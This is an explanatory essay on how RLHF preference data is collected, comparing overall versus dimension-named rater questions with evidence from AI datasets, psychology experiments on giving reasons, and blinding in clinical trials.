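# Should Human Raters Be Told Which Value Dimension a Comparison Tests?

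## How comparisons are collected and what a rater can be told

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments. Developers of chat assistants apply it after a language model has learned to predict text, to make its responses more useful, more honest or safer. A rater, a person the developer pays or recruits, reads a request and two responses to it and picks one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses to requests. Further training then shifts the assistant towards responses that score highly.

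Developers have asked raters two kinds of question. With an overall question, the rater chooses the better response and decides what counts. With a named question, the rater chooses the response that is better on one value dimension, meaning a quality such as helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. The choice of question can reverse the answer when each response is better in a different respect, but it should make little difference when one response is better in every respect.

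### From a choice to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential collection of comparisons run by the AI company Anthropic. Raters chatted with a language model. At each of the model's turns, they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Raters on the helpfulness task asked for advice or for help with a piece of text, and chose the more helpful and honest response. Raters on the other task tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response. Raters could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

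Details vary in later work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA for which three to five raters judged each pair. Each rater marked a preference on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and justified it in a sentence or two. Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that a scale with an even number of steps rules out ties. He adds that the winning response need not be correct or even good, only better than the alternative.

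To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same request, and d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The predicted chance that a rater picks A is then 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. This prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

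During training, the model incurs a penalty on every comparison equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the response the rater chose. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the less expected choice also changes the scores more. If 73 raters in 100 choose A and 27 choose B, the total penalty is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. The model therefore learns a narrow gap when raters split, and the formula does not distinguish a split over two nearly equal responses from a split between people who care about different things.

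Bai and colleagues checked the formula against comparisons held out from training. The predicted probabilities matched the raters' choices very well for a model trained only on helpfulness data. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

The penalty depends only on which response won, not on the rater's reasons or the question the rater was answering. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on the subject, Lambert lists what ends up in the single score as a result: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, the rater's culture, and "whatever the framing of the comparison nudged them toward". That last item is why it matters what raters are told before they choose.

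### A pair on which the two questions part

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a project at Peking University, illustrates the difficulty with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while Response B gives a full, well-organized answer. A rater asked which response is more helpful should pick B, because it does more of what the user asked, but a rater asked which is less harmful should pick A. Two responses form a conflict pair when, as here, each is better on a different dimension.

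Both named questions have easy answers here. To answer the overall question, the rater must also decide how much harmlessness counts against helpfulness, which is the trade-off weight. Few people would hesitate over a would-be serial killer, so the pair is a clear illustration but a poor guide to hard cases. If the request were about picking locks and the two kinds of response stayed the same, reasonable raters would probably disagree. Some would be thinking of burglars and others of people who have lost their keys, but the reward model would receive only their votes.

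### Four things a rater may know

Researchers often describe raters as "blind", but the word has at least four meanings here. It can mean that a rater doesn't know which dimension to judge, why the researchers chose the pair, what answer they expect, or how they will use the answers.

A rater who is blind to the dimension is asked which response is better overall, while an informed rater is told that the comparison concerns only, for example, harmlessness. The distinction is a matter of degree. Bai and colleagues named helpfulness and harmfulness but mostly let raters interpret the words. Wang and colleagues asked which response was better overall but supplied guidelines: raters of computer code had to check whether the code had enough explanatory comments, and raters of other languages had to mark down responses in the wrong language. An overall question with detailed guidelines may well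 steer raters more than a question that names a dimension without defining it.

Raters can be told what a comparison tests without being told the source of each response or asked to judge on that dimension alone. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and other universities studied whether people like assistants to draw on stored facts about them. They generated two responses to each of a participant's own queries, one with access to personal memories and one without. An AI system then screened 100 such pairs per participant and kept the 15 in which memory made the most substantial difference. In the instructions, the researchers told participants, "The responses differ in how they use memory," and asked only which response they would prefer to receive. The screen did not show which response had used the memories.

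For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Participants saw four responses to each everyday request and had to choose the one they preferred, without being given a criterion. The researchers had prepared three of the responses to vary along a dimension of human values, such as traditional to secular, and the fourth was a language model's default response. Raters may still infer what a comparison tests when nobody tells them. Someone who reads a religious and a secular reply side by side can work out what the set is about, and so can someone who sees a refusal next to instructions for committing murder.

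Third, a rater can know which answer the researchers hope for. "Blind" evaluations of models are usually the ones that hide this. For *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared 150 pairs of responses, each with one response from the original model and one from a version the researchers had trained further. The researchers put the pairs in random order and did not reveal which model wrote which response. This protects against favouritism towards a model, but it does not hide the researchers' standard for good work, which raters can pick up without being told. Dai and colleagues, for example, accepted a batch of judgments only if a sample of it agreed at least 90% with the research team's own view. They did not require 100%, partly because they feared passing on their own biases, but a rater whose batch is returned still learns something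 about the expected answer.

Finally, raters may know where their answers go. Arena, a public website where visitors compare AI models and vote, is open about this. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, told voters in 2026 that they were "guiding AI towards your values". Under its earlier name, LMArena, the company also explained that it gives some of the data back to the firms whose models it tests. A visitor who takes this seriously might vote for the assistant that everybody ought to have rather than the answer that suits her at the moment. Both approaches would probably lead to the same vote on the serial-killer pair, but they might not on the lock-picking pair.

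Purpose disclosure here means telling raters why researchers chose a pair or how they will use the answers. It can accompany either form of question. A developer could ask "Which response is less harmful?" and explain nothing further, or ask "Which response is better?" and explain that the answers will train a safety filter. An experiment that changes both the question and the explanation cannot show which one changed the raters' answers.

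### What the rater hears and what the reward model receives

A developer chooses separately whether to tell the rater which dimension a comparison tests and whether to include that dimension in the reward model's training data, which gives four combinations. If the rater is told, the comparison has a label recording the dimension, and the developer can keep that label in training or drop it. If the rater is asked only an overall question, the developer can still privately record what the pair was meant to test and use that record as a label.

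| | Label kept in training | No label in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Dimension named to the rater** | Dai and colleagues: separate questions on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a separate model for each | Bai and colleagues: separate questions, and one model trained on the mixture |
| **Dimension not named to the rater** | No clear case. Zhang and colleagues come nearest, but used the labels for analysis only | Wang and colleagues: an overall question, and one overall score |

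In the nearly empty cell, a developer would build pairs that differ in harmlessness, ask raters only which response is better, and label the pairs as harmlessness comparisons when training the reward model. Zhang and colleagues took the first two steps. They then coded each chosen response by its position on the value dimension (1 at one pole, 0 at the other, 0.5 for a balanced response) and averaged the codes for each participant. These averages described participants' values, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a reward model on the survey answers.

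*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is another example from the same cell, though an imperfect one because its participants knew that memory was at issue. They gave overall preferences, and in one version of the analysis the researchers trained a model to predict these preferences from a dozen features of each pair. Three of the features concerned memory, such as whether a response assumed more about the user than the evidence warranted. The model could therefore learn separate weights for memory use and general quality, although no participant had judged the two separately. This shows that a developer can recover some information about separate qualities from overall votes. Arena does something similar after collecting votes, using statistical methods to break them down into components such as tone, formatting and helpfulness.

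Other datasets do not fit into a single cell because raters answer several questions about the same pair. MultiPref, as described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has 10,461 pairs with four sets of answers each. Each set contains an overall preference and separate preferences on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The PKU dataset has two labels for each of 82,100 pairs, one for the safer response and one for the more helpful. Whoever later uses such data chooses which labels to keep, and on a conflict pair that choice alone determines which response counts as right. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which tests AI systems as judges, uses the helpfulness label as the correct answer and leaves the safety label aside.

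A lighter arrangement is to ask raters for an overall vote and offer them a list of reasons. Users of *DSArena* (2026), a site for comparing AI systems that analyse data, could tick tags such as "More accurate", "Better charts" or "Faster" when they voted, and 1,751 of the 2,038 comparisons have at least one tag. The tags name dimensions, but users aren't told to judge by them. However, raters who have seen such a list a few times are no longer quite like raters who have never seen it. The same is true of raters who give an overall answer and also rate the separate qualities of every pair.

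### How to measure agreement

Much of the argument over the two questions concerns inter-rater agreement, or how often independent raters give the same answer to the same item. Raw agreement is simply the percentage of items on which they match. Bai and colleagues found about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. Two people who choose at random between two responses will match half the time, though, so 63% is less impressive than it sounds. A chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa allows for this:

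kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, raw agreement of 63% gives a kappa of 0.26.

On graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" as more serious than one between neighbouring steps. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for their dataset, calculated after cleaning the data. They kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and removed pairs on which even those three were far apart. Their result is therefore not comparable to Anthropic's much lower figure, which is a raw percentage from unfiltered raters.

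Raters also sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments. Ten participants in the memory study repeated their judgments after three days, and they chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that some disagreement between raters is inconsistency, and changing the question will not make it reflect a difference in values.

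### Human comparisons in 2026

AI systems now supply many of the comparisons that people once made, and Lambert notes that teams new to RLHF often skip human data because it is expensive and slow to arrange. But people still make comparisons on a large scale. In 2026, Angelopoulos put Arena's total at more than 82 million votes, with over 10 million visitors a month. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though they had access to the strongest models.

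Much less of this data is public. Zhang and colleagues released 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, more than the 169,352 in Anthropic's public dataset. LMArena released 140,000 conversations in 2025 alongside *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers published 6,390 of the 6,858 votes they gathered on websites built by AI agents. The DSArena votes came from 779 users over four months.

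Instructions to raters are harder to find than the votes. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and an account of the methods behind it, and developers and their data suppliers normally keep the instructions they agree on private. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them. Lambert hosts a copy he recovered. For most commercial assistants, outsiders cannot tell whether raters were asked which response was better overall or which was better on a named dimension.

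## The case for asking one overall question

The argument for asking one overall question has four premises. Users judge a response as a whole. A choice between whole responses shows how people weigh one quality against another. Any list of qualities omits some that matter to users. Naming a quality may distort the rater's judgment. The evidence for these premises is uneven, and much of it comes from experiments that did not involve AI.

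### Whole responses and trade-offs

Someone who asks an assistant to plan a week of meals gets a single answer, with its helpfulness, honesty and tone mixed together, and either uses it or doesn't. A developer who wants to know which of two answers that person prefers can ask them directly.

This premise is most plausible when the rater and the user are the same person, but raters usually read requests that other people wrote and have to guess what those people wanted. A question about users' preferences also leaves out everyone else the response could affect. The would-be serial killer probably preferred the response with full instructions. Raters have more reason to take the victims into account when asked which response is "better" than when asked which one they would like to receive. Both are overall questions, but training on the answers could produce different assistants.

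The second premise matters most for conflict pairs. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller she can take in a day. One response gives a dose, and the other sends her to a pharmacist. Raters might call the dose more helpful and the referral safer, but those judgments don't settle which response the assistant should give. Unless the raters also weigh helpfulness against safety, the developer has to. An overall vote already reflects the rater's own weighting, and a developer with enough votes can estimate it, at least roughly.

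Research on consumer choice gives this premise some support. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes experiments in which people chose among fictional products such as cars, each with a long list of attributes, and rated how much each attribute mattered to them. Most people chose the option that came out best on their own ratings, whether they decided at once, thought it over or spent the interval on a distracting task, so their choices did reflect their weights. But the experimenters had listed the attributes. A rater has to notice the qualities of a response before she can weigh them, and she may miss a factual error.

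### What a question about personalization would have missed

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of memory in assistants, shows how much can depend on the question raters are asked. Participants built profiles of themselves from their ChatGPT histories and added recent events in their lives. For each query, one model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote two responses, one using nine entries from the participant's profile and one without memory. After discarding incomplete or careless work, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people.

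Participants knew that memory was at issue, but the instructions did not present personalization as desirable. The researchers varied how strongly they urged the model to use what it knew:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the response with memory | Preferred the response without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
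| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

If the judgments were spread evenly over the three instructions, each percentage has a margin of error of about six points, so the small gaps in the first two rows could be due to chance. The gap of almost 15 points in the last row is less likely to be. Preferences also varied by the model that wrote the responses. Under the middle instruction, participants preferred the responses with memory more often than not for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but for Gemini they preferred the responses without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%.

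If the researchers had asked which response was better personalized, the response that used the most facts about the participant would probably have won most of the time. A reward model trained on those answers would have encouraged more of the same, and the researchers would have had no way to discover that participants often disliked the result. They did not run this version, so this is an inference, but one of their examples makes it plausible. A participant with a presentation due the next afternoon asked when to work on it. The response with memory scheduled the main session for noon because the profile listed noon as the participant's most productive time. The response without memory laid out two work sessions, an evening rehearsal and some spare time the next morning. The participant rated the response without memory "much better", but would surely have chosen the noon schedule if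 asked which was better personalized.

A defender of named questions could fairly object that "better personalized" is a poor name and that different wording would have fixed much of the problem. If the researchers had asked which response made more appropriate use of information about the participant, a response that left the memories out could have won. But to choose that wording, a developer must already suspect that more personalization can be worse, and the researchers ran the study partly to find that out.

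Even the better wording would have missed a good deal. After the voting, the researchers showed a language model batches of pairs with the participants' choices marked and had it propose features that might explain them. They merged about fifty proposals into twelve, nine of which had nothing to do with memory. These included whether a response made a definite recommendation, whether it ended with a clear next step, and how much work the user had to do before acting on it. Few developers would have put those on a rating form in advance. Among participants whose votes the researchers had held back from training, the nine features alone correctly predicted 67.0% of clear preferences, compared with 62.5% for the three memory features alone and 72.8% for all twelve together.

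Knowing which qualities matter was also much less useful than knowing how much they matter. Giving GPT-5.2 explicit criteria raised its accuracy in predicting the participants' choices only from 58.1% to 59.6%. Always guessing "without memory" would have scored 55.0%. The model that learned its weights from the votes reached 72.8%. This supports the second premise, although the judge that gained little from the criteria was an AI system rather than a human rater.

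The weights give weaker support for the overall question. The number of headings influenced the votes most, followed by length. With the other features equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the memory response's lead in headings multiplied its odds of winning by about 1.9. The same increase in the relevance of the memories multiplied them by about 1.5. Participants may have found headings useful, or longer and better organized responses may also have been better in ways that the twelve features did not capture. The researchers point out that length is hard to separate from quality. But a developer who asks for overall votes will get votes that reflect the preference for headings, even if she doesn't want them to.

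She also gets very noisy answers. Participants who repeated their judgments chose the same response only 68% of the time, and with just 75 repeats the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Because of this noise, the researchers excluded every "slightly better" judgment when they trained and tested their model, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that had favoured one response. A question that named the value dimension might have produced more consistent answers, but they did not test one.

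### Jam, posters and the cost of giving reasons

The fourth premise, that naming a quality may distort the judgment, draws on an experiment with strawberry jam. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' opinions of jams with those of expert tasters. Each student tasted five jams, ranging from the experts' favourite to one near the bottom of their list. Half of the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. All of them then rated the jams. On average, the ratings of students who had written about their university subject had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship, compared with 0.11 for students who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams.

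The usual explanation is that people can't easily explain why they like a taste. When asked for reasons, they mention whatever is easy to describe, such as chunkiness or tartness, and then give it too much weight. If this also happens with AI responses, a rater who has to think about "helpfulness" may count the steps in a set of instructions and pay less attention to whether the instructions would work.

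Wilson and Schooler's second experiment is closer to rating AI responses quality by quality. They asked 243 students to choose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute seemed to have the separate effect of weakening the distinctions students drew between courses. If raters did the same, a reward model would learn smaller gaps between responses.

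There are good reasons to be cautious about the jam result. According to The MIT Press Reader, the students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had just written, possibly because they wanted to seem consistent. Wilson and Schooler tried to guard against this. According to a guide to the experiment by the psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, the experimenter threw the written reasons away, and a second experimenter, who did not know which students had written reasons, collected the ratings anonymously. But people may want to be consistent even when nobody is checking. Most students also wrote their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so their memories may have been fading. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts'. Five people are too few to show much, but raters who have both responses in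 front of them don't have to rely on memory.

A more basic objection is that disagreeing with experts about jam is not a mistake. Wilson raised it himself in a follow-up that judged choices by the participants' own later satisfaction instead of by expert opinion. For *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Each student then chose one to take home, unobserved. Of the students who had written down reasons, 14 of 22 chose a painting, compared with 20 of 21 in the other group. When an experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had written down reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

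This is better evidence for asking one overall question, because the same people who made the choices later regretted them. But the sample was small, and the effects seemed to come mainly from students who had taken few art courses. Wilson and colleagues also expected little effect with objects whose merits are easy to explain, such as a can opener.

Later experiments support that restriction. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that explicit reasoning made people's judgments worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, gave students a task closer to the rater's, judging pairs of stories. In one story, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter who has shot at her, and he promises to leave hawks alone. Some stories paired with it had the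 same plot but different characters, such as a country that sells computers to a hostile neighbour. Others had similar characters but a different plot. Students who gave reasons were worse at telling a deep resemblance, in plot, from a superficial one, in characters. Sieck and colleagues suggest that giving reasons helps when the relevant features are easy to put into words and hurts when they aren't.

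On that account, asking raters about the accuracy of a calculation should do little harm and may well help, while asking about warmth or tact is riskier. But a related theory, that people make better complex decisions when distracted, has not held up. The MIT Press Reader reports that many researchers could not reproduce the basic result, and that an experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage for distraction. These findings are evidence against any general rule that raters should think less, though they do not refute the jam experiment, which compared people who gave reasons with people who did not.

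The students in all these experiments also did something different from answering a named question. They analysed their reasons or rated a list of attributes before giving an overall preference, whereas a rater who answers a named question judges only one quality. The experiments bear more directly on raters who must justify an overall preference, as NVIDIA's did, or who rate several qualities of the same pair, as the MultiPref raters did. Because the NVIDIA raters were answering an overall question, a developer who takes the jam experiment seriously also has to worry about overall questions that require a justification. These experiments do not settle whether simply naming a quality changes what a rater notices.

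### Blinding in medical trials

Clinical trials provide another argument for telling raters as little as possible. Outcome assessors in a trial judge how patients have fared, for instance whether they can function normally again. Researchers try to keep assessors from knowing which patients received the treatment, because an assessor who hopes it works may see improvement where there is none.

Knowing which treatment a patient received can bias an assessor's judgment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues, examined trials that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors. Its main analysis covered 21 trials with 4,391 patients. The trials measured a treatment's effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome with and without the treatment, so 1 means no effect. On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated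 the effect by 36%. If blinded assessors' judgments gave an odds ratio of 0.80 for a bad outcome, a modest benefit, unblinded assessors' judgments would give about 0.51, which looks like a large benefit.

Hróbjartsson's group found a similar problem when assessors scored patients on a scale. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* estimated that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 68%, with a plausible range of 14% to 230%. A larger review of 66 trials, *Observer bias in RCTs* by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, put the average exaggeration at 29%.

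*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020), by contrast, found no average difference between trials with blinded assessors and trials without them. But it compared different trials, which can differ in many other ways, and its authors still recommended blinding. Hróbjartsson's comparison is more convincing because both kinds of assessor judged the same patients.

In the 2012 review, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and the whole bias came from misclassifying about 3% of the patients in a typical trial. This matters for preference data because a few errors in the same direction can distort a result more than many random ones, and a high rate of agreement will not reveal them.

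But none of this supports hiding the question from raters. In medicine, blinding an assessor means concealing which treatment each patient received, the definition used in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review from June 2026. The assessor still knows what she is measuring, and could hardly do her job without knowing. Hróbjartsson and his colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same outcome, so both groups of assessors were answering the same question.

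When raters compare AI responses, the model or training method that produced a response corresponds to the treatment, and the quality they judge corresponds to the outcome. The medical evidence is therefore a good reason to hide which model wrote which response, and a developer can do that with either kind of question. If anything, a medical assessor who scores a stated outcome is more like a rater who is told which quality to judge than one who must decide what counts.

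The medical evidence does bear on purpose disclosure in one situation, when knowing why a pair was chosen helps raters work out which response received the "treatment", even if the screen doesn't show it. In the memory study, one participant asked whether to watch some films in one sitting, and the response with memory included the words "Since you usually relax by watching TV". With memory already in mind, participants would have had little trouble telling which response used it. A rater who can tell is no longer blind, and one who also guesses which response the researchers hope will win may favour it for that reason.

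## The case for naming the dimension

Defenders of named questions mainly argue that they make votes more useful to the developer. A question about overall quality leaves each rater to choose a criterion, and her vote does not record which one she chose. If the question names the criterion, the developer knows what the vote was about, can decide later how much it should count, and can change that decision without going back to the raters.

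### What an overall vote leaves out

In the painkiller example, suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer the dose to the referral overall. All 100 may have weighed helpfulness against safety and found it a close call, or 60 may have thought only about helpfulness and 40 only about safety. Either way, the reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.4 in favour of the dose. A developer would want to know which happened, because an answer that 40 raters think is dangerous is worth another look.

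Now suppose she asks two named questions about the same pair. Of the 100 raters, 90 call the dose more helpful, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2, and 80 call the referral safer, a gap of 1.4. She can combine the two with a trade-off weight, w:

overall gap in favour of the dose = 2.2 − 1.4w

The dose wins by 0.8 when w is 1, and the referral wins by 0.6 when w is 2. A general assistant might use the lower weight and a service for teenagers the higher one, and both could rely on the same 200 answers. Dai and colleagues similarly trained assistants with seven different weights, from 0.01 to 100, on the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores. A developer with only overall votes can adjust the weight less freely, because those votes already reflect the raters' own weights.

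The gaps measure how lopsided the vote was, not how much good or harm is at stake. If every rater notices that one response is slightly ruder, the gap for politeness will be huge, even though the difference matters very little. So w doesn't really measure how much help would offset a given harm, and a developer who reads it that way could make serious mistakes.

Developers can also recover some of this information from overall votes, as in the study of memory in assistants. But asking raters specifically about organization would have helped explain why headings affected the votes so much in that study.

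This case assumes that the developer knows what raters' answers about a named dimension mean. "Helpful" and "harmful" are vague, and research teams have put very different amounts of work into defining them.

### Two tasks at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues mostly left the definitions to their raters, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for the lack of close checking. But when the researchers first reviewed their raters, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data, so "helpful" largely meant what those 20 people took it to mean.

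The researchers asked the helpfulness raters to consider whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, and warned them not to reward invented facts or web addresses. The researchers also wrote that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. A helpfulness vote could therefore also reflect honesty and, to some extent, harmlessness.

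The instructions for the red-teaming task had the heading "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". In a later message to their regular raters, the researchers suggested treating factual errors about important matters as harmful. A confident mistake about medicine could then count against a response in both tasks. That may be sensible, but it means neither set of votes isolates a single quality.

The direction of the question also mattered, even though asking which response is more harmful should give the same information about a single pair as asking which is less harmful. The red-teaming conversations continued from the more harmful response, so they got worse turn by turn. The researchers had wanted raters to be able to exploit the model's weaknesses fully, but they came to believe that this approach had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others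 to have raters mostly choose the better response.

### One rule at a time

A developer can make the question much narrower. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, a 2022 paper from the AI company DeepMind, describes Sparrow, a chatbot designed to answer factual questions. The researchers broke good dialogue down into written rules and asked raters about each rule separately. One rule was "Do not pretend to have a human identity". A rater can apply that rule by deciding whether Sparrow claimed to be a person, without needing a theory of harm.

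Sparrow's raters did two jobs, according to *Research helps AI chatbots be more truthful and less hateful*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. In one, they picked the best of several responses at each turn of a conversation and noted whether it was plausible and whether the search results supported it. In the other, they tried to get Sparrow to break a rule. The researchers used the two kinds of judgment to train different models. Sparrow was therefore a mixed case, in which raters answered named questions about faults the researchers could list in advance and a broader question about general quality.

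Narrow rules give answers a clear meaning, but someone has to choose the rules. DeepMind (2022) called Sparrow's rules preliminary and wrote that a better and more complete set would need input from experts on many topics, including policymakers and social scientists.

### Fourteen kinds of harm, then two rankings

The Peking University group behind Safe RLHF kept the broad words "helpful" and "harmless" but defined them at length. *BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, which Dai and colleagues also followed. The researchers took provocative questions from earlier red-teaming datasets and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write several answers to each.

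In the first stage, a rater read a question and one of its answers, then checked the exchange against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, theft, privacy violations and self-harm. The answer counted as safe only if the exchange posed no risk in any category. Because raters judged the exchange as a whole, an answer to a dangerous question could still count as safe. For example, if someone asks how to steal from a grocery store, an answer that explains the legal consequences can be safe.

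In the second stage, a rater saw several answers to the same question, each with its safety label from the first stage, and ranked them twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one. A rater who thought a label was wrong could flag it, and the research team would check it.

For the first two weeks, Ji and colleagues had raters judge safety and produce both rankings in one step. The raters and researchers disagreed so much about what counted as harmless that a large part of the rankings was unusable. In particular, they disagreed about whether an incorrect answer was harmful and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after the researchers introduced the separate stage with its 14 categories.

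This is good evidence that naming a dimension is not enough. Raters in the simpler version knew they were judging harmlessness but still meant different things by it. The definition seems to have helped, but the researchers also separated the two stages when they introduced it, so the categories may not explain all of the improvement.

The definition also differed from the everyday meaning of "harmless". Raters had to rank an answer with advice, facts and legal background as safer than a bare refusal, so the harmlessness ranking rewarded a kind of helpfulness. On political questions, a strong opinion counted as unsafe. Later users of the data who assumed the everyday meaning would misread some labels, though they could look up the instructions.

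The word "helpful" can lead raters in different projects to opposite answers. Ji and colleagues told raters that when someone asks about a crime plan, the more detailed and workable answer is the more helpful one. By that definition, the full answer to the would-be serial killer is more helpful than the refusal, whereas raters following Anthropic's instructions would probably have preferred the refusal. Anthropic's helpfulness raters seldom faced such a choice, because they were supposed to bring ordinary tasks. Still, a developer who merged the two datasets under the label "helpfulness" would be combining answers to two different questions.

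Getting raters to apply such definitions also takes work. Dai and colleagues learned from early consultations that raters might struggle with "artificially decoupled" dimensions, and they wrote two guides with examples. They also tested about 200 candidates against the research team's answers and kept the 70 who met the 90% pass mark. The researchers could be fairly confident about what a vote meant, partly because they had selected people who already judged as they did.

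### A criterion for every pair

A developer can write a new criterion for each pair instead of applying one definition to a whole dataset. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for 3,725 comparisons that test reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each comparison has a request, two responses, a written criterion and a verdict, which can be a tie.

In one example, someone asks how to find the password to a neighbour's wifi. The criterion is that the response should strongly discourage unethical behaviour and avoid suggesting anything illegal. The annotators preferred a response that declined and suggested talking to the neighbour about sharing the cost. Anyone who doubts their choice can check it against the criterion. The argument that naming the dimension gives a label a known meaning is most convincing here, because the criterion explains the label.

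A pair can also have several criteria, and the winner may depend on the criterion. The pairs of text responses averaged 2.7 criteria, and the pairs of generated images averaged 7.6.

To measure reliability, Jin and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that can be read in the same way as kappa:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

They report an alpha of 0.701, which means that the annotators disagreed about 30% as much as they would have by chance. But the researchers removed 38% of their samples, 23% because the criterion was too vague or too specific and 15% because the annotators could not reach a consensus on the better response.

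Removing the pairs that people disagree about will normally raise agreement on the rest. Jin and colleagues do not state whether they calculated alpha before or after doing so. Of every 100 original samples, 77 had a usable criterion, and 62 remained after the disputed samples were also removed. If the 0.701 describes the 62, and agreement on the 15 disputed samples was no better than chance, alpha for all 77 would be roughly 0.56. If the researchers calculated it before removing the disputed samples, 0.701 is a fair figure for comparisons with a usable criterion, and agreement on the published set is probably higher. Either way, the figure does not show how well people agree when the criterion is poor.

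The annotators were also unusual, because they were three computer science doctoral students who co-wrote the paper. Jin and colleagues state that the annotators based the criteria on the request, but the guidelines told them to examine both responses first and then describe ways one could be better. Someone who has seen both responses can write a criterion about a difference that is easy to see. A hired rater given someone else's criterion would probably find the job harder.

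Specialists wrote the criteria for their own project with both responses in view, but for nearly a quarter of the samples they produced a criterion that was unusable and had to be discarded. Of the samples with a usable criterion, about one in five (15 of 77) ended in disagreement, so even a written criterion leaves some room for interpretation.

Writing criteria by hand is also slow. For their training data, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write criteria for most of a further 69,000 pairs and used other AI models to check the results. They gave the reward model the criterion along with the request and the response. This reward model can score the same response differently under different criteria, so a developer can name the dimension when she uses the model and doesn't need a separate model for each dimension.

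### A judgment no user makes

The instruction about crime plans also leads to the most serious objection to this approach. Ji and colleagues told raters to "exclude safety and correctness" when they ranked answers for helpfulness, and added that law and morality were not important for this purpose. Hardly anyone reads an answer that way. A would-be robber might, but the woman who asks about a painkiller wants a dose that is safe for her. If the dose would damage her liver, the answer hasn't helped her. A rater who sets safety aside is judging something this user would never want by itself, and it is not obvious that the rater's judgment is useful as part of any larger assessment.

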